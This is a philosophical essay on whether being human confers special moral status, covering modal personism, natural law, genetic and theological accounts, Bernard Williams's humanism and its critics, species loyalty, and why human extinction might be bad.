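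Dogs pose a further problem for the view that a being has higher status if it could have been a person. McMahan and DeGrazia both imagine a genetic treatment that gradually gives a dog the mind of a person. DeGrazia argues that the dog would survive the change, just as you survived growing from a baby who was not a person. Once vets could offer the treatment, every untreated dog could have been a person. Kagan answers that this possibility comes in degrees, and that today it is so remote for dogs that it adds very little to their status. But then an untreated dog would gain status as more owners had their dogs treated, even though nothing about the dog itself had changed.

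Kagan is not confident that modal personism can be defended, though he thinks it deserves serious consideration. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a rationale for it beyond intuition. Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends what he considers its best version and answers several objections, but raises others that he thinks are harder to answer. The view fits some intuitions about brain-damaged humans better than plain personism does, but so far its critics have the stronger arguments about whether there is a rationale for it.

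On modal personism, an alien person would have full status, and so would an alien who lost her reason in an accident. Suppose the makers of a conscious machine left out one component that would have made it rational. The machine came much closer to being a person than Jane ever did, so Kagan would have to give it more weight than her, provided it would still have been the same machine with that component. This may surprise someone who was drawn to the view because it seemed to protect every human being.

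### What do people who favour humans believe?

Kagan also thinks that most people are modal personists, whatever they call themselves. Nobody watching Superman suffer from Kryptonite thinks his pain matters less because he comes from another planet, and nobody thinks this about the dying alien in the film *E.T.* If we gave extra weight to humans as such, we would think their pain mattered less.

A commenter on Practical Ethics objected that Superman is a poor test because he looks and behaves almost exactly like a human. Jaquet points to an experiment in which the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues described the "Atlans", aliens with human-like minds, and asked people whether they would save a human or an Atlan if they could save only one. A third said they would toss a coin, as Kagan would predict, but more than half chose the human. When the alternative was a newly discovered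 ape with similar mental abilities, 85 percent chose the human. This is good evidence against Kagan's claim, since he meant it to rule out both indexical and absolute speciesism. It doesn't show which kind people hold, because someone might save the human out of loyalty, like the sailor at the lifeboat, and still think that the Atlan counts for just as much.

Kagan's defenders could say that people use species as a quick guide to mental abilities, since people cite those abilities when asked why humans matter more. Jaquet suspects that people come up with this justification afterwards. He imagines glasses that, with very few mistakes, make only persons glow. If people cared only about personhood, they would buy the glasses and start treating the humans who didn't glow the way they now treat animals. He doesn't believe they would, and it is hard to disagree. He adds that being fair to E.T.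 wouldn't clear anyone of speciesism towards pigs, just as a white woman who looks down on Black people is a racist even if she thinks Asians are her equals.

Timmerman (2018), in *You're Probably Not Really A Speciesist*, reaches a conclusion like Kagan's by a different argument. He argues that people who say humans matter more would give up the claim if they saw what it implied. In his first example, Anomaly is the daughter of human parents, but a huge random mutation has made her DNA so different that she could never have children with a human. She looks like any other girl and has the mind of a dog. In his second, Irene is a disabled woman who also has the mind of a dog. A mad scientist has altered her to look like a dog too, but her DNA is still human. Anomaly isn't human if DNA is what makes someone human, and Irene isn't if bodily traits are. Yet hardly anyone would say that either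 of them matters less for that reason, so Timmerman concludes that people never really believed that being human is what counts.

Jaquet expects people to answer that Anomaly and Irene are both obviously human, and that any biologists' definition that excludes either of them is wrong. He also thinks that a person who drops a belief on discovering its consequences did hold it until then. For example, a vegan who thinks it wrong to eat any animal, and gives up that belief on learning that oysters feel nothing, has changed his mind. These replies seem right, but people still need to explain what they mean by "human". Perhaps they are responding to the fact that Anomaly and Irene both have human parents, but that is a fact about ancestry, which is quite different from rationality.

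### Belonging to a rational kind

Some philosophers base every human's moral status on the kind of creature she is, as Carl Cohen does with his claim about a rational essence. Natural law philosophers, who follow Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, similarly hold that a human being has a rational nature from the beginning of her life. They think injury or illness may stop her from using it but can't take it away. On this view, Jane is as secure as Grace, because neither woman's status depends on what might have happened to her.

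Lloyd asks why someone's moral status should depend on what members of her species can typically do rather than on what she can do herself. If we do judge her by a group, he sees no reason to choose her species over a larger or smaller group. Imagine that a scientist edits human genes so that humanity splits into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who differ only in that they can't have children together. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation is born with a severe mental impairment, and so are a few B-humans. The typical A-human is now impaired, so if status depended on what is typical for a species, an impaired A-human would have a lower status than a B-human with exactly the same impairment, which seems absurd.

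A natural law philosopher can answer that a being's nature isn't determined by what the average member of its kind is like. On this view, the A-humans have the same rational nature as their parents, and something has gone wrong with all of them at once. This answers the example as Lloyd tells it. But if the A-humans went on for a hundred thousand years, healthy and fertile, and none of them ever reasoned, at some point it would become strange to insist that they were all damaged. If we can't learn their nature from what normal members do, it is hard to know how we could learn it. DeGrazia doubts that living things have natural purposes at all. If they do, he says, then cars are about as good a candidate for having interests, since they also have functions.

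Rational aliens belong to a rational kind, so they would have the same standing as humans, including any aliens with brain damage. A conscious machine is harder to classify because the first one would have no parents, no species and no normal adults to compare it with. If DeGrazia's remark about cars is right, a machine built to reason has a rational nature as much as we do, and keeps it when it breaks down. A natural law philosopher will probably say that only living things have natures of their own. In that case the machine's standing would depend on its actual abilities, and it would lose that standing if it lost them, while a human with brain damage would not. Humans would then have a real advantage over the machine, but they would share it with every living creature of a rational kind.

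### The genes for moral agency

S. Matthew Liao tries to justify the same protection for humans by appealing to something scientists could examine in a laboratory. Liao (2010), *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposes that the genetic basis for moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons, is enough to make someone a holder of rights. Newborns can't act for moral reasons, but they have the genes from which that ability normally develops. So does a child whose brain failed to grow because of an accident in the womb. Liao's account differs here from one based on potential, because the child has no prospect of becoming a moral agent. Liao doesn't regard the view as speciesist, because a member of any species could qualify.

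Liao (2012), *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, answers three objections from the philosopher Christopher Grau. Grau thinks the account leaves out some beings who deserve rights and gives rights to others who don't. He also thinks Liao treats these genes as valuable for their own sake when they are valuable only for what they produce. Liao maintains that none of these objections undermines the account, and he criticises Grau's own preference for something closer to traditional speciesism.

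Liao's account might leave out someone like Jane. If her genes for moral agency are missing, and not merely prevented from working, she has no rights on this ground. Liao can reply that she may have rights on another ground, since he claims only that having the genes is sufficient for rights, not that it is necessary. The opposite worry is that the account includes too many beings. An anencephalic infant has the genes, so on this account it has the same rights as an adult, although it will never be conscious. Many people will accept that more readily than they would accept Jane's exclusion.

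Grau's point about value is more damaging. Genes matter to us because of the minds they help to build, and when they can't build one, it is hard to see what is left to respect. Genes whose effects are permanently blocked also look like a clear example of what Jaquet calls a merely biological property. Liao would have to explain why these genes can give someone a higher status when the genes for eye colour can't.

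An alien could have a genetic basis for moral agency, or some equivalent. A machine has a program instead of genes. If the instructions for building a moral agent are enough, even when they are never carried out, then a program stored on a disk might have rights. Liao could reply that the instructions must be inside a living organism. He would then need to explain what the organism adds, and that can't be a mind, because the anencephalic infant doesn't have one.

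### Dignity as a gift

The Catholic Church grounds human dignity in creation by God, not in any capacity that humans have. Leo XIV (2026) sets out this view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) largely about artificial intelligence. He writes that the value of persons "does not depend on what they achieve or produce", and he warns against the idea that people have to earn or justify their worth, and against valuing them more the more efficient they are.

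On this view, babies and severely disabled people have full dignity, and showing this takes no theory about their genes or what they might have been. Leo also says that persons are ends in themselves and that nobody should ever use them as mere instruments. Dignity in his sense therefore works more like a right than like extra moral weight. It rules out using a disabled man for his organs, but a doctor with one painkiller can't use it to compare the man's headache with a dog's.

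People who don't believe in God will see no reason to accept any of this. *Moral Status*, a bioethics chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that what people hold sacred varies so much between cultures that an object's sacredness is better understood as its importance to those who revere it. On this view, others have reason to respect that importance. A critic could say the same about the sacredness of human life. But a believer can answer that disagreement doesn't show that everyone is wrong. People also disagree about equal consideration for animals, and Singer doesn't take that as a reason to give it up.

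Believers face the harder question of why being created by God should give humans more weight, since God presumably made other animals too. The traditional answer is that God made only humans in his own image. Theologians have often taken this to mean that humans share in God's reason or freedom, but this brings back the problem of infants, who can't yet reason or choose freely. If it means instead that God chose a special relationship with humans, no capacity is needed, but critics will ask whether God had any reason for the choice. A believer may find the question misplaced, since parents love their newborn without first judging it better than other babies.

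Unusually, Leo's encyclical applies this account to plans for improving on humanity. A passage quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* describes transhumanism as the use of technology to increase human performance. Posthumanism, in its more radical forms, is the hope that humans will merge with machines and their surroundings, and even that humanity will surpass itself in "a new evolutionary stage". Leo opposes both with a Christian humanism in which people become more than human through God's grace. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), published two months earlier, likewise treats a person's identity as a gift and a task that starts from the body she has been given.

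If worth doesn't depend on performance, a machine that reasons better than we do isn't worth more than we are, and its abilities give us no reason to make way for it. A personist can't say this as easily, because she thinks higher status comes from abilities. But the same principle prevents Leo from dismissing a machine because it performs badly. Whether an alien or a machine had dignity would depend on God's relationship to it. A believer might be confident that an alien had dignity, since God would have created it too, but doubtful about a machine built by engineers, and testing the machine's intelligence couldn't resolve that doubt.

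Of these accounts, Leo's comes closest to grounding special moral value in being human, though he traces human dignity to God, not to the species. The others would all give a rational alien the same moral status as a human, so they don't support the majority in Caviola's experiment, who would save a human before an Atlan with the same kind of mind.

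## Can being human be a reason in itself?

Those who appeal to rationality, missed possibilities, genes or dignity all look for a feature that gives human beings extra moral weight. Bernard Williams thought no such feature was needed. If a woman dives into a river and explains afterwards that there was a human being in the water, Williams would say that she has given her reason, and that a theory of personhood would add nothing to it. He defended this view, which he called humanism, in a lecture near the end of his life, published after his death as *The Human Prejudice* (2006).

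### Important to whom?

Williams begins with the old belief that human beings matter to the universe. Petrarch and other Renaissance writers celebrated human excellence, while Luther thought humanity was wretched and fallen, but they all assumed that God was watching. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell assumed something similar when he wrote mournfully about how tiny and short-lived we are. Humans can rank low on a cosmic scale of importance only if such a scale exists. Williams thinks it doesn't, so we are neither important nor unimportant to the universe.

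We still matter from one point of view, our own. Someone who favours humans can therefore mean that they matter more *to us*, and critics misread her if they take her to mean that humans matter more in absolute terms. This makes Williams an indexical speciesist, since nothing he says gives a Martian a reason to put humans first. He argues only briefly that the cosmic point of view is an illusion, and a Catholic like Leo XIV, who believes that God values every human being, will disagree.

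### A reason without supporting reasons

Critics reply that "she's one of us" is also what racists say. Williams thinks that racists have seldom offered this as their whole reason. They discriminated without giving any reason until someone challenged them. Then they needed a reason that at least looked relevant to who should get a job or a vote, so they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weak. These claims were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system of discrimination going.

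People who favour humans do so openly, and campaign for human rights. But they don't give supporting reasons, and Williams thinks the obvious ones wouldn't help. Humans have languages, literature and technology, but it is hard to see what literature has to do with whether we may eat pigs. To connect the two, we would have to say that the world is better for containing literature than for containing whatever pigs do, which brings back the cosmic scale. Even then, humans might not rank highest. Williams points out that insects are among evolution's most spectacular products, and we spray them with insecticide without first proving it is better that we flourish than that they do.

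In a long reply to Williams, the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that the contrast with racism is an accident of history. Racists could have appealed to race alone, and people who favour humans could have given bad reasons, such as that humans have souls. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answering that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked and never said they had to work that way.

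Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's objection still matters. Hopster's example of a racist who drops the bad science and treats being white as a reason in itself shows that a preference can be a prejudice even when people offer no reasons for it. Williams admits this, and says that a critic may even take the lack of reasons as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. He also mentions a less flattering explanation of why racists gave reasons and people who favor humans don't, which is that other people could demand reasons from racists, while pigs can't demand them from us.

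Williams argues that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, but animals never will. He concludes that the only question about our relations with animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about his relations with women or black people would already be prejudiced, because they have their own views about how to live with him. This is a real difference between animals and oppressed people, but it doesn't show that we may give animals less weight. A man with severe brain damage may never argue with anyone either, and most people don't think this makes his pain matter less.

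### Why should rationality matter?

Singer holds that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because a person is rational and self-aware. Personists ask Williams why being human matters, and he asks them why these properties matter if being human doesn't. A personist might answer that we value them, but we also value human beings as such, so she is in no better position than Williams. Or she might say that the world is better for containing rational, self-aware creatures. Williams thinks this assumes the cosmic scale again, along with the comforting idea that it favors abilities most of us happen to have.

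Savulescu thinks a personist can give another answer by appealing to facts such as the badness of pain, which he thinks gives everyone a reason to relieve it whether or not they care about it. He sees no need for a god or a cosmic order to make this true. Williams can dismiss this answer only if he is right that no reasons apply to people regardless of what they care about.

Savulescu also doubts that people value humanity as such. Williams observed that if we hear of human beings trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking anything more about them. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the case so that the trapped humans are permanently unconscious. They expect us to feel much less urgency, and conclude that we were responding to personhood all along. If you could save either a permanently unconscious human or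 a kindly alien with all the abilities of a person, they think you must save the alien. If the choice were between the same alien and an ordinary human, they find it plausible that you may save the human. So they allow that being human might matter a little, though personhood matters far more.

The unconscious human is a poor test, however, because someone who will never wake up has little or nothing to lose in a fire. A fairer test would compare a man with the mind of a dog to an actual dog, both awake and frightened. Most people would rescue the man, and personhood can't explain why.

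### The observer who feels everything

Many utilitarians, including Singer, correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and is impartial. In the simplest version, he wants as little suffering as possible. Human sympathy tends to fade with distance, whether between places, families, nations or species. These utilitarians think the observer's view should guide our actions because his sympathy doesn't fade in this way.

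One of Williams's two complaints about this observer is that he would see all the suffering animals inflict on each other, which suggests we should be policing nature. Utilitarians usually answer that we have better uses for our time. Williams finds this unconvincing and thinks the whole idea is crazy. But a philosopher can also accept the conclusion. Grau quotes a newspaper article in which McMahan said he was inclined to think we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out.

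The other complaint is that nobody has seriously imagined being the observer, who is supposed to feel the suffering of every creature as vividly as we feel our own. Williams thinks that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if he could, and any other planet like it. He concludes that we have to care unequally to stay sane, and that doing so is not a prejudice. We can extend our sympathy to animals, and he thinks we have reasons to, but we do so as human beings, which fits our use of the word "humane" for kindness to animals as well as people.

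Singer and Savulescu both reply that Williams chose an observer who cares only about suffering. Singer has always counted pleasure and satisfaction too, and thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who did the same to want the planet destroyed. Grau thinks this misses the point, because someone in that much torment would get little consolation from also feeling all the world's pleasures. He compares this to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha tells his brother Ivan that he wouldn't torture one small child to death, even to make everyone happy in the end.

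Grau may be right about how the observer would feel, but it isn't clear why we should do what someone in agony would want. A doctor after a train crash can give equal weight to forty injured passengers without feeling forty people's pain, and feeling it would make her worse at her job. Singer's principle also works without an observer. A farmer choosing between helping Hugh and helping Pete needs only a rough idea of how much each would gain. So Williams has a good argument against using the observer as a model for human feeling, but it does little to weaken equal consideration.

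### The visitors

Williams finally considers a point of view that is neither cosmic nor ours, that of intelligent aliens who land on Earth and, unlike pigs, can argue with us. If they have come to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate whether they have the right, and that we should defend ourselves. The case is harder if the aliens are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live closely with us.

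In Williams's main example, the aliens are reasonable, benevolent and fairly good-looking. They have been much more successful than we have at running peaceful societies, and have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble. So they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters will call on people to stand up for humanity, which Williams says is an appeal to loyalty to their species. He compares them to members of an ethnic group who don't want a larger group to absorb them.

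He thinks we already have this loyalty, and that it explains why we give humans special consideration without checking each individual's abilities. We rarely notice it because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

The collaborators don't think loyalty is a good enough reason to resist, because they accept only principles they could share with any rational being, including the aliens. Williams asks what they would do if the aliens decided that humans were beyond reform, and that this part of the universe would never improve until someone removed them. He doesn't say the collaborators would have to agree, but if they hesitated, he doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't another selfish prejudice. He writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

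Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu thinks we could justifiably resist, because self-interest can give us reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal morality would permit us to resist. Elsewhere in his reply, Savulescu allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

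Williams moves too quickly from universal principles to collaboration. Someone who thinks all persons have a right not to be killed can resist the aliens without mentioning her species. She would object in the same way if humans planned to remove the aliens, so she has no reason to suspect herself of prejudice. She could also say that nobody may alter a person's mind without consent, which would cover the aliens' milder plan. Williams's question is therefore hardest for utilitarians like Singer, who would let total welfare override such rights. Appealing to rights would not help if the aliens harmed nobody and merely persuaded each generation to have fewer children. Anyone who still wanted to resist would need a reason more like the one Williams describes, and some opponents of successionism have turned to him for it.

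### "Human being" as an everyday idea

Savulescu says repeatedly that species is arbitrary. To be human is to have certain chromosomes, or to be able to breed with other humans, and he can't see why either should matter morally. He asks us to suppose that half the people we know turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't treat them any differently, so he concludes that we don't care about species.

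Grau agrees that we wouldn't treat them differently, but thinks this is because we would still regard them as human. The idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and it was never the idea of a creature with a particular genetic code. Grau takes this point from several philosophers, including Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond. Diamond (2018) later defended Williams herself in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, arguing that some of his critics have misunderstood him.

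Diamond (1978) gives the fullest account of this everyday idea in *Eating Meat and Eating People*. She starts from the fact that we don't eat our dead, except in extreme need or as part of a special ritual. We don't eat a healthy man who dies in a car accident, even though nobody would have to kill or hurt him to do so. We don't eat amputated limbs either. Our refusal can't come from respect for the dead man's interests or abilities, since he no longer has any. Diamond argues that his family's distress can't explain it either, because eating him would upset them because of what it is to eat a person.

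Diamond thinks many other customs are like this. We give a funeral to a baby who died at two days old, but not to a puppy, though the baby had no abilities that would account for the difference. We also give people names. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind, who owns the school, calls a pupil "Girl number twenty", and she thinks this is a different sort of wrong from cheating the girl out of an inheritance, because he is failing to treat her as the kind of being who has a name. In Diamond's view, these customs are part of how we learned what a human being is, rather than something we decided human beings deserved after discovering what they are. Children also learn the difference between people and animals by sitting at a table where people eat animals.

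Diamond's argument might seem to justify slavery too, since children in a slave society learn what slaves and masters are by watching who serves whom. She replies that slaveholders withhold something from people whom they still, in a way, recognise as human. If a man frees his slaves on his deathbed, a hard-headed fellow slaveholder may think him foolish, but would think him insane if he freed his cows. Diamond also recalls George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he couldn't bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he saw him as a fellow creature.

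This reply works well against oppressors who half know what they are doing, but less well against a society whose members feel no such tension. If our customs settle who counts as human, it is hard to see how a whole society could be wrong about it. Diamond could appeal to the customs of other societies, or to what the slaves say, but then she would be judging local customs by a standard outside them.

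Diamond is a vegetarian, but she thinks Singer's arguments miss what is wrong with how we treat animals. On his view, there should be nothing odd about a vegetarian eating a cow killed by lightning. She prefers to appeal to feelings that people already have, as in a poem she quotes about parents who read their children stories about farm animals and then serve them the same animals for dinner. People can come to see animals as fellow creatures who live and die on this earth as they do, and can pity them. But she thinks this feeling grows out of our ideas about human life. If we tried to think of ourselves as just one animal species among others, she says, we would lose the basis for telling anyone how to behave, because animals as such have no obligations.

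The everyday idea helps Williams because, if "human" doesn't name a biological category, Jaquet's argument about merely biological properties doesn't apply. But the idea becomes harder to use against outsiders. The silicon people count as human because they have lived among us as neighbours, had names and gone to funerals. If an android grew up in a family and did all this, many people might come to think of it as human too. Someone who hoped humanism would always put the descendants of *Homo sapiens* first will need a narrower definition, and will then have to answer Savulescu's question about why chromosomes matter.

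### Which loyalties are acceptable?

Even if people feel loyal to their species, they might be wrong to act on that loyalty. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that parents have special duties to their children and considers whether humans might have similar duties to each other. He places relationships on a spectrum. The bond between parent and child clearly matters, nobody thinks it matters that humans and beetles are both animals, and loyalty to one's race is pernicious. He puts species close to race because he thinks members of a species share only biology. Most humans are strangers to each other, so the bond isn't personal. Nor is it based on shared values, as membership of a culture may be, because some severely impaired humans can't share our values any more than animals can.

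He adds that Martians, who would share no such bond with us, would have reason to treat a severely impaired human better than an animal only for our sake, much as we are considerate to other people's pets for their owners' sake. Loyalty to the species might still be useful if it made people kinder to its most vulnerable members. But McMahan thinks that it also leads people to ignore the interests of animals, and that the animals harmed far outnumber the impaired humans who benefit.

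Defenders of the bond have to say what it consists of besides biology. Pugh and colleagues suggest a shared history in which humans developed language, reasoning and culture together. Chimpanzees share our earlier history but weren't part of that. Robert Nozick speculated in a 1983 review, quoted in Milburn's *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* (2018), that members of any species may legitimately give their fellows more weight than a neutral observer would. He thought we see every human, however impaired, as part of a tapestry of human history, civilisation and family life, and animals as part of a different one. He was uneasy about this argument because scoundrels can also say that some differences are too great and complicated to explain.

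His unease was justified, since a racist can also appeal to shared history, some of it real. Nozick also excused the lack of a theory of why species matters by saying that hardly anyone had tried to produce one. Three decades later, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that people had since tried, and that their failure suggested there was no such theory.

Pugh and colleagues look for a general test of which loyalties are justified. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, you may save your brother, but you may not save one stranger over two because he is the same race as you. The philosopher John Cottingham explains this by asking which loyalties belong in a flourishing human life. On his account, family loyalty does, but racial loyalty doesn't, because people flourish more in societies that have given it up. Pugh and colleagues object that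 this would make racism acceptable if it ever helped people to flourish. They propose instead that a loyalty is justified when the relationship behind it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, the history that humans share might justify a weak preference for other humans, which we could act on only after meeting our duties to all persons, human or not. They admit that their account needs more defence, and that without that defence the preference might turn out to be a bias like racism.

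Kieran Setiya claims much more for the bond in *Humanism* (2018). He holds that we have reasons to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. Both claims cover people born with severe cognitive disabilities. His view is closer to what most people believe than a weak preference that only breaks ties, but it needs a stronger answer to McMahan.

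Williams doesn't offer a test. He knows that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and says that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways of treating animals. He also notes that many people approve of group loyalty when the group is weak and disapprove when it is dominant, and leaves it to others to explain why. In his own example, the aliens are more powerful than we are, so the resisters look like a minority defending its way of life. With pigs and chickens, we are the dominant group. Someone could therefore support the resisters and still think that loyalty to humans doesn't excuse what happens in slaughterhouses.

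This may be partly because loyalty can give us a reason to help our own side without giving us a right to harm others. A father may save his drowning daughter before a stranger's child, but he may not take the other child's kidney to save her. If the same principle applies to species, it would allow a sailor to pull a human into the lifeboat before an alien, but it would rule out most experiments on animals that we wouldn't do on humans with similar minds.

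Harm can't be the whole explanation of why racism is wrong, because a man who always throws his only rope to a white swimmer rather than a black one is a racist even though he harms nobody. Perhaps he wrongs the black swimmer by treating a member of his own society as less than a full member. An alien whose family had lived here for three generations could make the same complaint, but one who arrived yesterday could not. If this is right, favouring humans over other beings is easiest to defend when those beings are complete outsiders, and gets harder to defend the more they share our lives.

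### What if someone doesn't feel the loyalty?

Savulescu thinks that Williams's humanism depends on his theory of reasons. According to the theory, you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from motivations you already have, could lead you to do it. These motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. For example, a man who hates exercise but wants to see his grandchildren grow up has a reason to exercise, even if he has never made the connection. If nothing he cared about could lead him to exercise, he would have no reason to.

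Savulescu objects that, on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that such parents might come to care if they thought and imagined more carefully, starting from other things that matter to them. This reply covers most parents, but if no amount of reflection could lead a particular parent to care, Williams would have to accept that this parent has no reason to.

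The attack on personism depends on the theory that all reasons depend on our motivations. If pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about, then personists and utilitarians have a foundation that is neither cosmic nor merely human. The claim that loyalty to humanity is a good reason depends less on the theory. Grau points out that if some reasons don't depend on our motivations, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity, just as parents have a reason to care about their children. But anyone who says this has to show that the bond between humans is more like parenthood than like race, which McMahan denies.

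Under his own theory, Williams doesn't have that task, at least when he is talking to people who already feel the loyalty and would keep it after thinking it through. But a racist could use the theory in the same way. Most racists would probably lose some of their loyalty if they gave up their false beliefs and imagined other people's lives more fully. If one didn't, Williams could call him cruel and try to stop him, but he couldn't say that the man had a reason to change. He also couldn't say that Singer, who has thought about loyalty to the species for decades and rejects it, has any reason to join the resisters.

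## Would the end of humanity be bad apart from the harm to the people alive?

Williams's aliens could end humanity without hurting anybody, by persuading each generation to have fewer children than the last. If that would be bad, there must be some loss in it besides harm to people who are alive. Derek Parfit argued that there is such a loss near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compares three outcomes:

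1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the smaller war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

Counting deaths gives the opposite answer, because in a world of eight billion people the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills only 80 million more. Mogensen points out that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, but others will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like Parfit's "further-loss views". On the rival "equivalence views", extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so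 a painless and voluntary end need not be bad at all.

Parfit noticed that people could agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness that never came about, while others, who care little about the sum of happiness, would regret the end of progress in science, art and justice.

### The people who would never live

Suppose humanity recovered from the smaller war, and 100 million people were then born each year for a million years. That would be 100 trillion lives, more than 12,000 for every person the war killed. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99 percent, measured by the number of people who would never live. If every good life makes the world better, Parfit is right by an enormous margin.

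But most people don't think this way about having children. A couple who could have a happy child and decide against it haven't failed to help anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

This neutrality is hard to define. Suppose the couple could have no child, a fairly happy child or a very happy child. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, then having either child seems exactly as good as having none. The two outcomes with a child would then be equally good, although the one with the very happy child is plainly better. John Broome concluded that "neutral" can't mean "equally good" and must mean something vaguer, such as "impossible to rank". He then objected that this vagueness is "greedy", because it stops real harms from counting as making the world worse overall. If we can't rank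 a world with trillions of future people against a world without them, we may also be unable to say that a war which kills billions and prevents those trillions makes things worse.

Johann Frick defends neutrality by arguing that our reasons to make people happy apply only if those people exist, much as a reason to keep a promise applies only if someone has made the promise. Nobody makes promises just so that more promises will be kept. This seems a better account of how people think about having children, but it implies that the absence of trillions of future people can't be what makes extinction bad.

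Even people who reject neutrality may find that adding up happiness gives the wrong answer about which futures are worth having. According to Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects that losing a utopia would matter terribly but losing a dystopia would not, even if the dystopia contained more happiness. For example, a tyranny of 100 billion people with one unit of happiness each contains more happiness than a just society of ten billion people with eight units each.

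### Humanity as something to sustain

Frick explains the loss by humanity's final value. To show that this value gives us a reason to keep humanity going, he also needs a view about how we should respond to things that have it. Someone who values tigers wants there to be tigers, but doesn't think she should breed as many as the forests can hold. Similarly, valuing humanity means wanting it to continue, which requires some people to have children, but not any particular couple. Nor does it give anyone a reason to create a person merely because that person would be happy.

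People have always had children partly for reasons other than the child's own good, such as wanting a family, and few of us object if the child can expect a decent life. So wanting children to be born for the sake of a species may be less odd than it seems.

It is less clear what the valuable thing is. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, thinks that few people, when pressed, take humanity to be just the humans now living. People talk about it almost as a corporate body that exists independently of its parts. She also notes that many people build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. If Frick values humanity for its capacities, he has to say whether he would be content if some other creature had them. He could answer that he values these capacities as they have developed in one particular history, just as someone can love a painting for its colours without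 accepting another painting in the same colours as a substitute.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any value we recognize besides the welfare of future people will eventually conflict with it, and that nobody has a plausible way to settle the conflict. Suppose the last generation could keep humanity going only by having children whose lives would be short and painful. Hardly anyone thinks they should, but many people would say yes if the children's lives would be good, though somewhat worse than their parents'. Frick has to draw a line between these cases and has no formula for doing so. I doubt that this refutes him, because we also have no formula for dividing a city's spending between museums and hospitals, and few people conclude that art is worthless. Fanciullo avoids the conflict by holding that only the welfare of future lives matters, but this requires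 rejecting neutrality.

### What we would stop caring about

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from what people already care about. By "the afterlife" he means that other people will go on living after we die. He asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Almost everyone would be dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would first work out whether the end of all love and creativity outweighs the end of all torture and injustice. Many would also find that some of their work no longer seemed worth doing. A cancer researcher, for example, may not expect a cure in her lifetime, and even an immediate cure would now help people only for a short while.

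In this doomsday case, everyone you love who outlives you dies violently and too soon, which could explain much of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but people sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex. Scheffler doesn't rely on these details. He claims only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do, which he calls the afterlife conjecture.

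If he is right, we are less selfish than we tend to think, because in one respect it matters more to us that strangers come into existence than that we and our friends survive. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and people don't treat this as a catastrophe. But they would regard universal infertility as one, even though it wouldn't shorten anyone's life.

Scheffler thinks the people in the novel would still be in despair if robots could care for them in perfect comfort when they are old, so their despair is not only worry about who will look after them. He also doubts that they would feel better if they had grown up knowing they were the last generation.

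Scheffler thinks the end of humanity would matter to the last generation in itself, not only because they would lose much of what made their lives worth living. The prospect of extinction would strike us as a *reason* to care less about our work. A mineral deficiency could also make us lose interest in our work, but we wouldn't conclude that we valued the mineral. And if a drug could make the last generation falsely believe that humanity would go on, few people would expect it to give that generation's work its point back.

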